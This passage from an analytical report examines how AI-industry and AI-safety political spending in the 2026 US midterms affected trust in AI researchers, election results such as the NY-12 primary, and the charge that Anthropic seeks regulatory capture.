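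Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, compared an attack ad from an unknown group with one from a candidate. The group's ad was more effective, but the advantage disappeared when people learned about its donors. It made no difference whether the donors were many people who gave small sums or a few who gave large ones. AI safety groups that replace a few rich donors with many small ones may therefore gain little with viewers, at least for their attack ads.

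In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) later worked together to test the small print at the end of an ad. They recruited 2,020 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks and showed them a professionally made ad against a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. One version listed four donors who had each given between $1.1 million and $3 million to the sponsor, "USA Forward". Another included a statement that the group did not disclose its donors.

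Erickson's rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale whichever version of the ad people saw. It fell somewhat less when the ad named the donors, but the difference from the version with no disclaimer was small enough to be chance. The line about undisclosed donors had little effect, which the researchers think may be because it was too subtle for viewers to notice. This would also explain why secrecy did more damage in the 2013 experiment, where participants read a whole article about it. Public First's parent body need not publish its donors, so a news story about hidden money is probably a bigger threat to Public First than any disclaimer.

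These experiments mainly measured whether donors make an ad less persuasive. Critics of AI safety spending worry about the reverse, that the ad will make its donors less persuasive when they warn of catastrophe. The 2016 experiment comes closest to testing this, because it also measured people's opinion of USA Forward. People rated the group lowest when they knew its donors, though the difference between that rating and the one with the usual disclaimer could have been due to chance. But USA Forward was a made-up group with no reputation for research, so it had much less credibility to lose than a well-known scientist.

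Candidates can avoid some of the blame for an attack. In *Attacks without Consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments with ads that were identical except for the sponsor. They found that candidates benefit when an outside group attacks their opponent for them. Viewers might blame the group's donors instead, if they learn who the donors are.

### Suspected motives

Trust in scientists also depends on who funds them. Beall and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they suspected of seeking personal gain. If the same is true of AI, people will trust an Anthropic researcher less than a professor, even if neither gives money to a campaign.

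According to the same review, it is well established that people lose trust in speakers who seem to serve their own interests or those of a special interest group, and can gain trust in speakers who argue against their own interests. An AI developer who warns that AI could kill everyone may gain trust this way, because companies do not normally call their own products deadly. But the warning does not earn that trust from people who already see it as a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules, and a donation to candidates who favour regulation could strengthen their suspicion.

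People may be more tolerant of persuasion when they expect it. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment about climate scientists in which a persuasive message increased trust if the audience had learned that most such scientists aim to persuade, and reduced trust if the audience thought they aimed only to inform. This fits with Zhang's finding that an unexpected endorsement did more harm. A nonprofit that openly campaigns for AI safety may therefore lose less credibility by funding candidates than a laboratory that presents itself as a neutral source of research would.

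### How far the results apply to AI

Zhang made sure that half the participants knew about the endorsement. If only one Trump supporter in ten had heard about it, and reacted as Zhang's participants did, Trump supporters' average trust in the journal's impartiality would have fallen by just 0.06 standard deviations. Donations that few voters know about would do similarly little harm to average trust in AI researchers.

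A gift to a network with arms for both parties is less visible and less clearly partisan than *Nature*'s open endorsement of Biden, so an AI donor might lose less trust among the other party's supporters than the journal did. But the donor is easier to accuse of acting to raise the value of its shares than *Nature* was, so it might also lose trust among some people in its own party.

It is also unclear how long the effects last. Zhang questioned people only once, and researchers writing in The Conversation about the 2020 endorsement experiments could not tell whether the loss of trust persisted. But real events can change opinions outside online surveys. Pielke cites a study of the 2017 March for Science, which found that liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved and conservatives' worsened. Those rallies drew more than a million people, though, and few political donations attract that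 much attention.

None of these experiments included lawmakers, but Pielke reports a recollection from Frank Press, who led the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s. Press said the Academy never studied Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield because around 60% of its members had signed a petition against it. He believed politicians would dismiss any report the Academy produced, however balanced the committee. Press never tested this belief, so the story is weak evidence of how politicians would have responded, but it does show that experts who take sides can lose influence just by expecting others to stop listening.

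### A direct test

Research on how audiences respond to warnings about AI is still sparse. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for their views on the risk before and after the event. They all attended the same event, so the survey can't show whether a speaker with a different employer or a history of political donations would have had a different effect.

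An experiment could answer this by giving everyone the same short warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Half of the participants would learn that it came from an Anthropic researcher who owns shares in the company, and half that it came from a university scientist with no financial stake in AI. Researchers would also randomly assign one of four descriptions of the speaker's political giving:

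- no information about donations
- a gift of $500,000 to a network that supports candidates of both parties
- a gift of the same size to a group that supports only Democrats
- the gift to the two-party network, with the added information that AI investors had already put more money into a rival one

If people mainly object to self-interest, the donation should hurt the Anthropic researcher's credibility more than the university scientist's. If they object to partisanship, Republicans should react more strongly to the gift that helps only Democrats. The last description would test whether people forgive spending that responds to the other side's money, as defenders of counterspending hope.

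Participants would rate the speaker's knowledge and honesty, estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and say whether they support a particular safety law. Zhang's climate result makes it important to measure trust and belief separately. Participants would then read a second warning, from a researcher who had never donated, to test whether any distrust of the first speaker had spread. Researchers could also offer everyone a report on AI risk and count how many asked for it, as Zhang did with the vaccine article.

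The sample would need to be about 8,400 people. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters' trust in scientists in general fell by about 0.15 standard deviations, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small requires around 700 people per group. There would be 12 groups, because researchers would test four descriptions of the speaker's giving and report results separately for Republicans, Democrats and independents. They would need to question participants again some weeks later to see whether the effects had faded, and a smaller version could test journalists and congressional staff. They would also need a separate poll to find out how many voters had heard about the real donations, because an experiment that tells people about a donation can't measure how many would have noticed it themselves.

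## How did voters react to AI money in 2026?

Only 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future in April 2026, although it had already raised more than $75 million. The 9% figure comes from the POLITICO Poll, reported in *Poll: The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas that voters don't fully support* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). The pollsters surveyed 2,035 adults between 11 and 14 April, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to the news site TokenPost. The polling firm, Public First, is unrelated to the political network of the same name that backs AI safeguards.

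By comparison, 48% had heard of the National Rifle Association and 36% of the Planned Parenthood Action Fund, Doherty and colleagues report. Only 3% had heard of Fairshake, even though it had spent heavily in 2024. When the pollsters asked who was spending most on the midterms, the largest group of respondents, 29%, wrongly chose oil and gas. The donors behind AI safety campaigns were probably no better known than Leading the Future, because their network was younger and had raised less. Any direct damage to AI researchers' standing with voters was therefore probably slight at that point.

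The poll also asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. They were "much less likely" to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser rules on AI than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and tech companies, though the article's text gives no percentages for this question. The preference fits with the rest of the survey, in which two-thirds of respondents wanted lawmakers either to regulate the AI industry strictly or to set broad principles for it, and 44% thought AI was developing too quickly. That last view was almost equally common among Trump and Harris voters.

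This is encouraging for people who fund AI safety campaigns, but it is weak evidence about their own credibility. Doherty and colleagues describe the question as identifying each group by the policy it wanted. A respondent who distrusts AI companies could prefer the group that wanted stricter policy without knowing that some of its money comes from people who work at one of those companies.

Many Americans also dislike political money whatever its purpose. In the April poll, 41% said special interest groups had too much influence, 23% the right amount and 12% too little. *Republicans and Democrats agree on 1 big election issue* (2026), another Politico story from the same polling series, reports that 72% think there is too much money in politics and only 5% disagree. Majorities in both parties call special interest spending a type of corruption. Jim Renacci, a Republican former congressman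 from Ohio, told Doherty and colleagues that many people don't judge the money until they realise where it comes from. If he is right, safety donors could also lose support once an opponent publicises their gifts.

### The primary in New York's 12th District

Voters in one part of Manhattan heard far more about AI money than most Americans did. Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, was retiring, and his seat was so safely Democratic that the party's June primary would in effect choose his successor. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law.

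Bores had tried to write a bill that the industry could accept. He revised it repeatedly with contacts at AI companies, to the dismay of some allies, and dropped a requirement for outside audits, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (Scola, 2026). The legislature passed the bill by huge margins in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul weakened it further before signing it that December. Some in the industry still saw it as "a line in the sand", Scola writes.

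In November 2025, a month after Bores entered the race, Leading the Future pledged to stop him. It promised to oppose candidates who "play political games with the future of American leadership", according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Bores used the attacks in his campaign, telling voters that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI.

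The safety side started slowly. In March, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* put the super PACs' spending at $2.55 million, of which $602,208 supported Bores. Each side shared a poll that seemed to show its ads were working, but the two polls contradicted each other. By June the safety side had far overtaken its opponents. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen promised $3.5 million as a "counterweight" to the attack ads, and the new Guardrails Alliance joined with money from teachers' unions, professors' unions and others.

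Bores's rivals attacked him over this support. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, said he would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. This is the clearest case from 2026 of opponents using safety money against the candidate it was meant to help. But because the accusation was about crypto, voters who believed it had reason to doubt Bores's independence but no particular reason to doubt what AI researchers say about catastrophe.

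Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second in a field of five. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Nadler and Hochul had endorsed him. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, most people expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had supported him with $10 million.

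In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But Greg Brockman had given his own money to Leading the Future, and Anthropic had barred the use of its gift in federal elections. Lasher ignored both distinctions, and neither appeared in the headline of Rogelberg's article. Rules about whose money pays for what may satisfy lawyers but do little to protect a company's reputation.

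### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for AI spending on Bores vary from $19 million to $27 million, mainly because some cover only his supporters or only the two big networks.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | over $8.1 million | Stan |
| Public First, for Bores | about $12 million | Politico |
| Public First, for Bores | about $15 million | Stan |
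| All safety groups, for Bores | $19 million | Rogelberg |
| Both networks, for and against | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| All AI groups, for and against | $27 million | Rogelberg |

Stan's two figures add up to about $23 million, slightly more than the $21.3 million that Sledge found in federal records. If Sledge's total is right, Public First spent about $13 million, between Politico's estimate and Stan's. Roughly $6 million of the $19 million for Bores would then have come from smaller groups such as Larsen's. None of these totals includes Bloomberg's support for Lasher.

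The groups supporting Bores together spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent against him, and Public First alone outspent it according to every estimate. His defeat is therefore weak evidence that the industry's attack ads work. It was also a disappointing result for AI safety donors, who spent more on Bores than on any other candidate.

### Whether the attack helped Bores

Supporters of regulation think Leading the Future's campaign backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money AI safety groups could raise and drawn attention to their issue.

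Calvin and Carson both wanted Bores to win, so they have reason to favor this explanation. Bores's rise also has other possible causes. He had only just entered a crowded race when the attacks began, several rivals later withdrew, and his supporters spent about $19 million promoting him. Nobody can tell from the final vote how much of his support came from anger at the attacks and how much from ordinary advertising.

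The better evidence predates most of the money. In November 2025, Weigel (2025) noted in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had been far from the front of the race and that becoming the network's first enemy had given his campaign "a nice boost". Bores, a local politician, suddenly had national press coverage. This suggests the attack raised his profile, though it doesn't show how many votes he gained.

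In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) explains why the cryptocurrency industry's methods might fail for AI. Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, could punish politicians in 2024 because few voters cared about crypto, so few had reason to mind who was paying for the ads. Piper argues that Americans are beginning to care intensely about AI, so an AI super PAC draws attention to the subject on which its candidates are weakest.

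But voters may not care enough about AI for this argument to hold. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. He also dismissed Carson's talk of a strategic victory, telling Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed."

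Even some people on the industry's side thought the attack was a mistake. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future should perhaps have supported Bores, since Lasher might do more harm to the industry. The network's election-night statement didn't mention Bores, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run such a negative campaign again.

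Another result from the same day suggests that candidates can campaign against AI money without losing Republican voters. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after criticising AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, Axios reports. This was only one state contest, so local conditions may explain his win better than his message about money does.

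### Second thoughts at OpenAI

The industry's spending also caused trouble inside OpenAI. Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. They never paid the second half, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company", and that he had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it.

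Brockman had always described the donation as personal, but employees criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the rival Guardrails Alliance. The Alliance later claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed Brockman's mind. In his message, Brockman apologised to colleagues and mentioned the distraction the super PAC had caused them, which supports at least the claim about pressure from inside.

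Brockman gave to the safety side's opponents, and his gift damaged his whole company's reputation among people who knew it well. Colleagues, journalists or other scientists might likewise hold the personal donations of Anthropic's researchers against Anthropic. But Brockman's critics objected to the aim of the spending as well as to the spending itself, and they were willing to pay for election work of their own. Donations that support regulation might not have upset them at all.

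OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in early October and said AI money in politics was clearly not working, as Stan reports. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, presented the remark as an admission of failure. Altman spoke a month before the general election, so he can only have been judging the primaries and the public mood. He also had good reason to distance OpenAI from a super PAC that had embarrassed it.

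### The results in November

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The network's largest investment in a competitive race failed. According to Stan, two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the spending at nearly $4.1 million.

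The table compares the two sides in the races that White lists as competitive. It includes only those where Leading the Future or a group that favours stronger safeguards spent money, and it marks the groups that spent only in the primary.

| Race | Spending | Amount | Did the group's side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.1 million | No |
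| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), primary | $509,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), primary | $960,000 | No |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), primary | $977,000 | Yes |
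| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), primary | $263,000 | Yes |

Leading the Future, the industry's network, lost both of its races, while the safety groups were on the winning side in four of five. The candidates' parties explain these results almost as well as the idea that voters punished the industry's network and rewarded its opponents. Every Republican in the table except Ricketts lost, including the one Public First had supported in Alabama. The safety groups did better largely because they more often helped a Democrat.

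Other races fit this pattern. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2.1 million on Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and they all lost. It spent only $81,000 in Kansas, too little to have provoked much of a backlash. Democrats also won the Senate race in Texas, where White lists spending by the cryptocurrency industry but none by AI groups. Stan cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI network lost.

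Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres contributed to their victories, so the national swing may partly reflect the reaction against AI. The two are hard to separate with only a handful of races, especially because the two losing candidates backed by Leading the Future were both Republicans.

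The results are even harder to interpret because the groups chose which races to fund. The money was not assigned at random, as it would be in an experiment, although an observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) called the spending "a real experiment". A super PAC that supports likely winners will have a high success rate whether or not its ads persuade anyone, while one that supports struggling candidates will have a low success rate even if its ads help them.

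Backing candidates who are already likely to win can greatly inflate a group's success rate, as Fairshake's record shows. Its spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so its overall success rate would be just as uninformative.

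Primaries avoid the problem of the national swing because all the candidates belong to one party. In March, AI and cryptocurrency groups spent nearly $20 million on the Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost there too, as Brown (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. But this total combines two industries, and White warned at the time that the groups might have opposed strong candidates. By July, after more primaries, Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

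### Votes and beliefs

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Stan. These votes were the clearest evidence of what voters thought of the AI industry, and they are much easier to interpret than a Senate race because voters weren't also judging a candidate's party or personality. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

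However, a vote against a data centre doesn't show that the voter believes warnings of catastrophic risk. People can oppose data centres because they fear higher electricity bills or water shortages, and still think talk of human extinction is absurd. They can also believe the warnings but welcome the jobs a data centre brings. Opposition to data centres doesn't always decide elections, either. In a Republican primary in Utah, Karianne Lisonbee campaigned against Representative Blake Moore over a large data centre project that he had declined to oppose, and Moore won.

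The New York result is no better as a measure of belief. Lasher and Bores agreed so closely that when a reporter asked Bores to name a policy on which they differed, he couldn't. Voters could support either man whether they were terrified of AI or never thought about it. Even if Bores had won, safety donors could not have treated his victory as proof that the public accepted their warnings.

Pollsters could have come closer to an answer by surveying the same Manhattan residents in autumn 2025 and again after the primary, asking how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how far they trusted AI researchers and whether they knew who was paying for the ads. People in the neighbouring 10th District, who followed much of the same local news but did not vote in this race, could have served as a comparison. If trust had fallen more in the 12th District than in the 10th, and mostly among people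 who knew about the donors, that would have been evidence that the spending had damaged AI researchers' credibility.

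## Does election spending strengthen the charge of regulatory capture?

Few voters in 2026 knew that Anthropic's staff were helping to pay for campaign ads, but the company's critics in Washington and the technology industry did, and many of them already accused it of regulatory capture.

The charge rests on the fact that large companies can afford to comply with safety rules more easily than small ones. Writing reports and hiring evaluators costs much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that a law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), so the law would take 0.03% of it. A start-up with revenue of $100 million would lose 20%. A leading company can therefore gain from a law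 that raises its own costs, because the law hurts its smaller rivals far more.

Some critics see Anthropic's warnings, lobbying and donations as parts of one business plan. They argue that frightening lawmakers is a good way to pass a law thatburdens start-ups with paperwork, since a legislator who fears mass deaths won't worry much about that burden. Campaign money can then help the legislators who act on that fear.

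### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of how principle and profit can support the same law in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he wrote as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, Yandle found that some companies were afraid of losing costly regulations he had expected them to oppose. His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists, who objected to drinking, lobbied for these laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors. Yandle thought such alliances worked best when the public already had a serious worry, and he noted that politicians need resources to get elected.

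Under the theory, the Baptists can be sincere and right about alcohol. It explains who gains from a law, and a law can be good even if bootleggers gain from it. Yandle later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

The bootlegger is also an imperfect match for Anthropic. Sunday closing laws did not restrict him because he ignored them, whereas an AI company would have to obey the rules it asks for. Yandle mentions a closer parallel from the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a clause in Magna Carta that made all cloth in the realm conform to the London standard. The weavers had to obey the rule too, but they already met it, while their competitors elsewhere had to adapt.

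Marc Andreessen, whose firm later helped launch Leading the Future, applied Yandle's idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He cast people who sincerely feared a catastrophe as the Baptists, and chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source software as the Bootleggers. Andreessen argued that the Bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he wrote, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but the law Congress passed left the same banks much larger.

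The best-known proposal for regulating AI at the time came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wanted the government to license AI systems above a certain level of ability, though he too said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023). Anthropic was not yet the main company suspected of seeking it.

### Sacks's accusation and the company's reply

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The quarrel seems to have been mainly about SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had endorsed and that requires the largest AI developers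 to publish their safety protocols.

The Decoder reported that Clark called the accusation "perplexing". In a statement that month, Amodei pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

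The exemption answers the simplest version of the charge well, because the start-up in the example above would pay nothing. But it doesn't protect a company that has grown just past the threshold. If that company had revenue of $600 million, the hypothetical $20 million cost would take 3.3% of it, about a hundred times Anthropic's share. The point about customers is weaker, because start-ups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and a company can want fewer competitors while wanting more customers, such as start-ups that build apps on its models.

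### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, of $20 million, on 12 February 2026, four months after Sacks's post. The company wrote that it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", and that "vast resources" had gone to political groups on the other side. It denied that the policies it wanted were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny of companies like Anthropic. It mentioned no limit on how the group could use the money.

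Journalists assumed that Anthropic's $20 million gift would help candidates. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* linked the gift to Public First Action's super PACs, and Quartz reported that the gift was meant to support candidates. Bloomberg, the *Washington Post* and the AI newsletter Transformer made the same assumption.

In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic had won a $200 million agreement with the Department of War the previous summer. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes a spokesperson's reply that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". For two months, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the press.

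Transformer argues that this silence probably helped Public First. Anthropic's apparent support made the group look like a credible opponent to Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors, although Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending by then. Meanwhile, Anthropic took the blame for election ads that its money could not pay for.

Anthropic gave a second $20 million on 21 July. This time it stated that neither gift could go towards influencing the election of "any candidate for federal, state, or local office". The federal ban on contributions from contractors doesn't cover state and local races, so Anthropic's restriction goes further than the ban requires.

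The restriction has less effect than it seems, because money that Anthropic gives for public education frees other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's money may even increase how much the nonprofit can legally spend on elections. A 501(c)(4) group usually has to keep election work below half of its total spending, so if Public First Action spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under the limit. Education can also look a lot like campaigning. In one ad, the group told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urged them to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that this doesn't necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules.

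Amodei and his staff were free to fund campaigns themselves. In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC Public First. The gift became public on 15 July, six days before Anthropic promised that its own money would not influence any election. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that five other Anthropic employees had given more than $2 million between them. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found that outlets differed on the number of donors (four or five) and the total given ($1.26 million or $2.2 million).

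Amodei's $1 million gift is weaker evidence of conviction than a junior researcher's gift. Kahn reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At that valuation, a founder who owned 1% of the company would recover the $1 million if the gift raised the company's value by about 0.01%.

Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, for donations to candidates. It registered in April and plans to support both parties, and employees can each contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Many large companies have such PACs, but candidates can now receive donations that carry Anthropic's name, which makes it harder for the public to understand that the company's own $40 million is not election money.

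### How outsiders read the money

Most outsiders ignored these distinctions. In June, two months after the restriction became known, News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) still described the super PACs that supported Alex Bores in New York as an "Anthropic-backed network". Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) presented the second gift as the AI sector's latest attempt to influence policy. Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026) had already described the two networks as opposing sides in a civil war within one industry.

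In its September study of AI money, the Campaign Legal Center grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI", a tiny set of companies and investors who were buying influence over their own regulation, as oil and drug companies had done. It named Anthropic among the donors in "an open effort to elect candidates" who shared the donors' policy preferences. Two months before the study, Anthropic had said that none of its gifts could be used to elect candidates.

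The Center's complaint is a more serious sign of damage than an attack from Sacks, because the Center has no evident stake in AI and wants tighter control of corporate money in general. But its complaint is that rich companies drown out everyone else, and it would say the same about a company whose warnings were entirely true.

### Whether the gifts spread the accusation

Anthropic's donations can't have created the charge of regulatory capture, since Andreessen and Sacks made it before the company gave anything. Sacks's later remarks also suggest that the money mattered little to him. He repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026, after a guest claimed that Amodei expected Anthropic to become the world's only private company, which Anthropic denies. In Kahn's account of the dispute, Sacks objected to Anthropic's use of fear and its eagerness for regulation but did not mention the donations.

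There are some signs that the charge later spread to other people. In September, Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw the company's safety campaign as a power grab in disguise. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat now at a think tank, told Earle that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Two days earlier, Crozier (2026) had extended the suspicion in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* to organisations that warn about AI and receive money from the company's allies.

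The Campaign Legal Center was also criticising Anthropic by September, but this may not have been a change of view. Its May complaint, announced in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), named only two super PACs from the industry's side and alleged that they had hidden their spending behind shell companies. Anthropic had no part in that, so its absence from the complaint doesn't show that the Center approved of the company's gifts.

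Any of several other events between February and September could have brought Anthropic new critics, even if it had made no political donations. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chip maker Nvidia, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction a national news story nine days before Crozier's article.

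The gifts probably made an old accusation easier to repeat. An argument about compliance costs takes several steps to explain, while a headline can state the $40 million figure, as the one on Earle's article did. Researchers could test this by counting how often the press accused Anthropic of capture in the weeks before and after each gift, and comparing any increase with the effect of other news about the company.

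*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes an October filing in which Anthropic warned prospective investors that its positions on AI regulation and its dealings with policymakers could expose it to "political backlash".

### What the rules would cost

Critics can judge the charge of regulatory capture better from Anthropic's record on particular laws than from its donations. The table shows Anthropic's position on each law and who would gain or lose from it.

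| Measure | Anthropic's position | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 | Opposed it in July 2024 | New duties for leading developers |
| California's SB 53: publish safety protocols | Supported | Small cost to large developers; firms below $500 million exempt |
| Massachusetts proposal: outside evaluation every four months | Supports | Repeated cost to developers, including Anthropic |
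| Illinois SB 3444: limits on liability for disasters | Opposes | Protection for leading developers, including Anthropic |
| Tighter export controls on AI chips | Supports | Cost to chip makers and Chinese developers |

SB 53 resembles the rule about London cloth. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted approaches similar to its own, and argued that without a law, companies might "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. The law serves the public interest and also Anthropic's commercial interest, because a company that spends heavily on safety does better if its rivals have to do the same. But these rivals are also very large companies and can afford the spending.

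The Massachusetts and Illinois bills are harder to reconcile with the charge. OpenAI and Google oppose the Massachusetts proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If costly rules protected the largest companies, Google should welcome this one, since it can pay evaluators more easily than almost anyone. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill under which leading developers would not be liable if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed it in April. A company that cared only about profit would have accepted the protection, unless it thought good publicity was worth more.

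Delays could matter more than paperwork. If a powerful model has to pass tests before it goes on sale, the company with the best unreleased model loses the most, and its rivals gain time to catch up. Amodei made a similar argument in August, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks replied that a regulator would create long queues, and called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. A queue could ruin a start-up that is short of cash, but only if it has to join, so which companies lose most from delays depends on which models the law covers.

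Anthropic's filing for investors offers some support for Amodei. Lansing reports that the company warned that the rules it favours could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence. Still, it would be strange to tell investors this if the rules were meant to make them richer.

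Anthropic's proposals on China suit its business much better. Besides export controls, it has called for action against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. Much of the burden would fall on Chinese developers, but American start-ups that use their cheap models could also lose a supplier, and an exemption for small companies would not prevent that. The proposals would weaken some of Anthropic's competitors, although Amodei can point out that the company has given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

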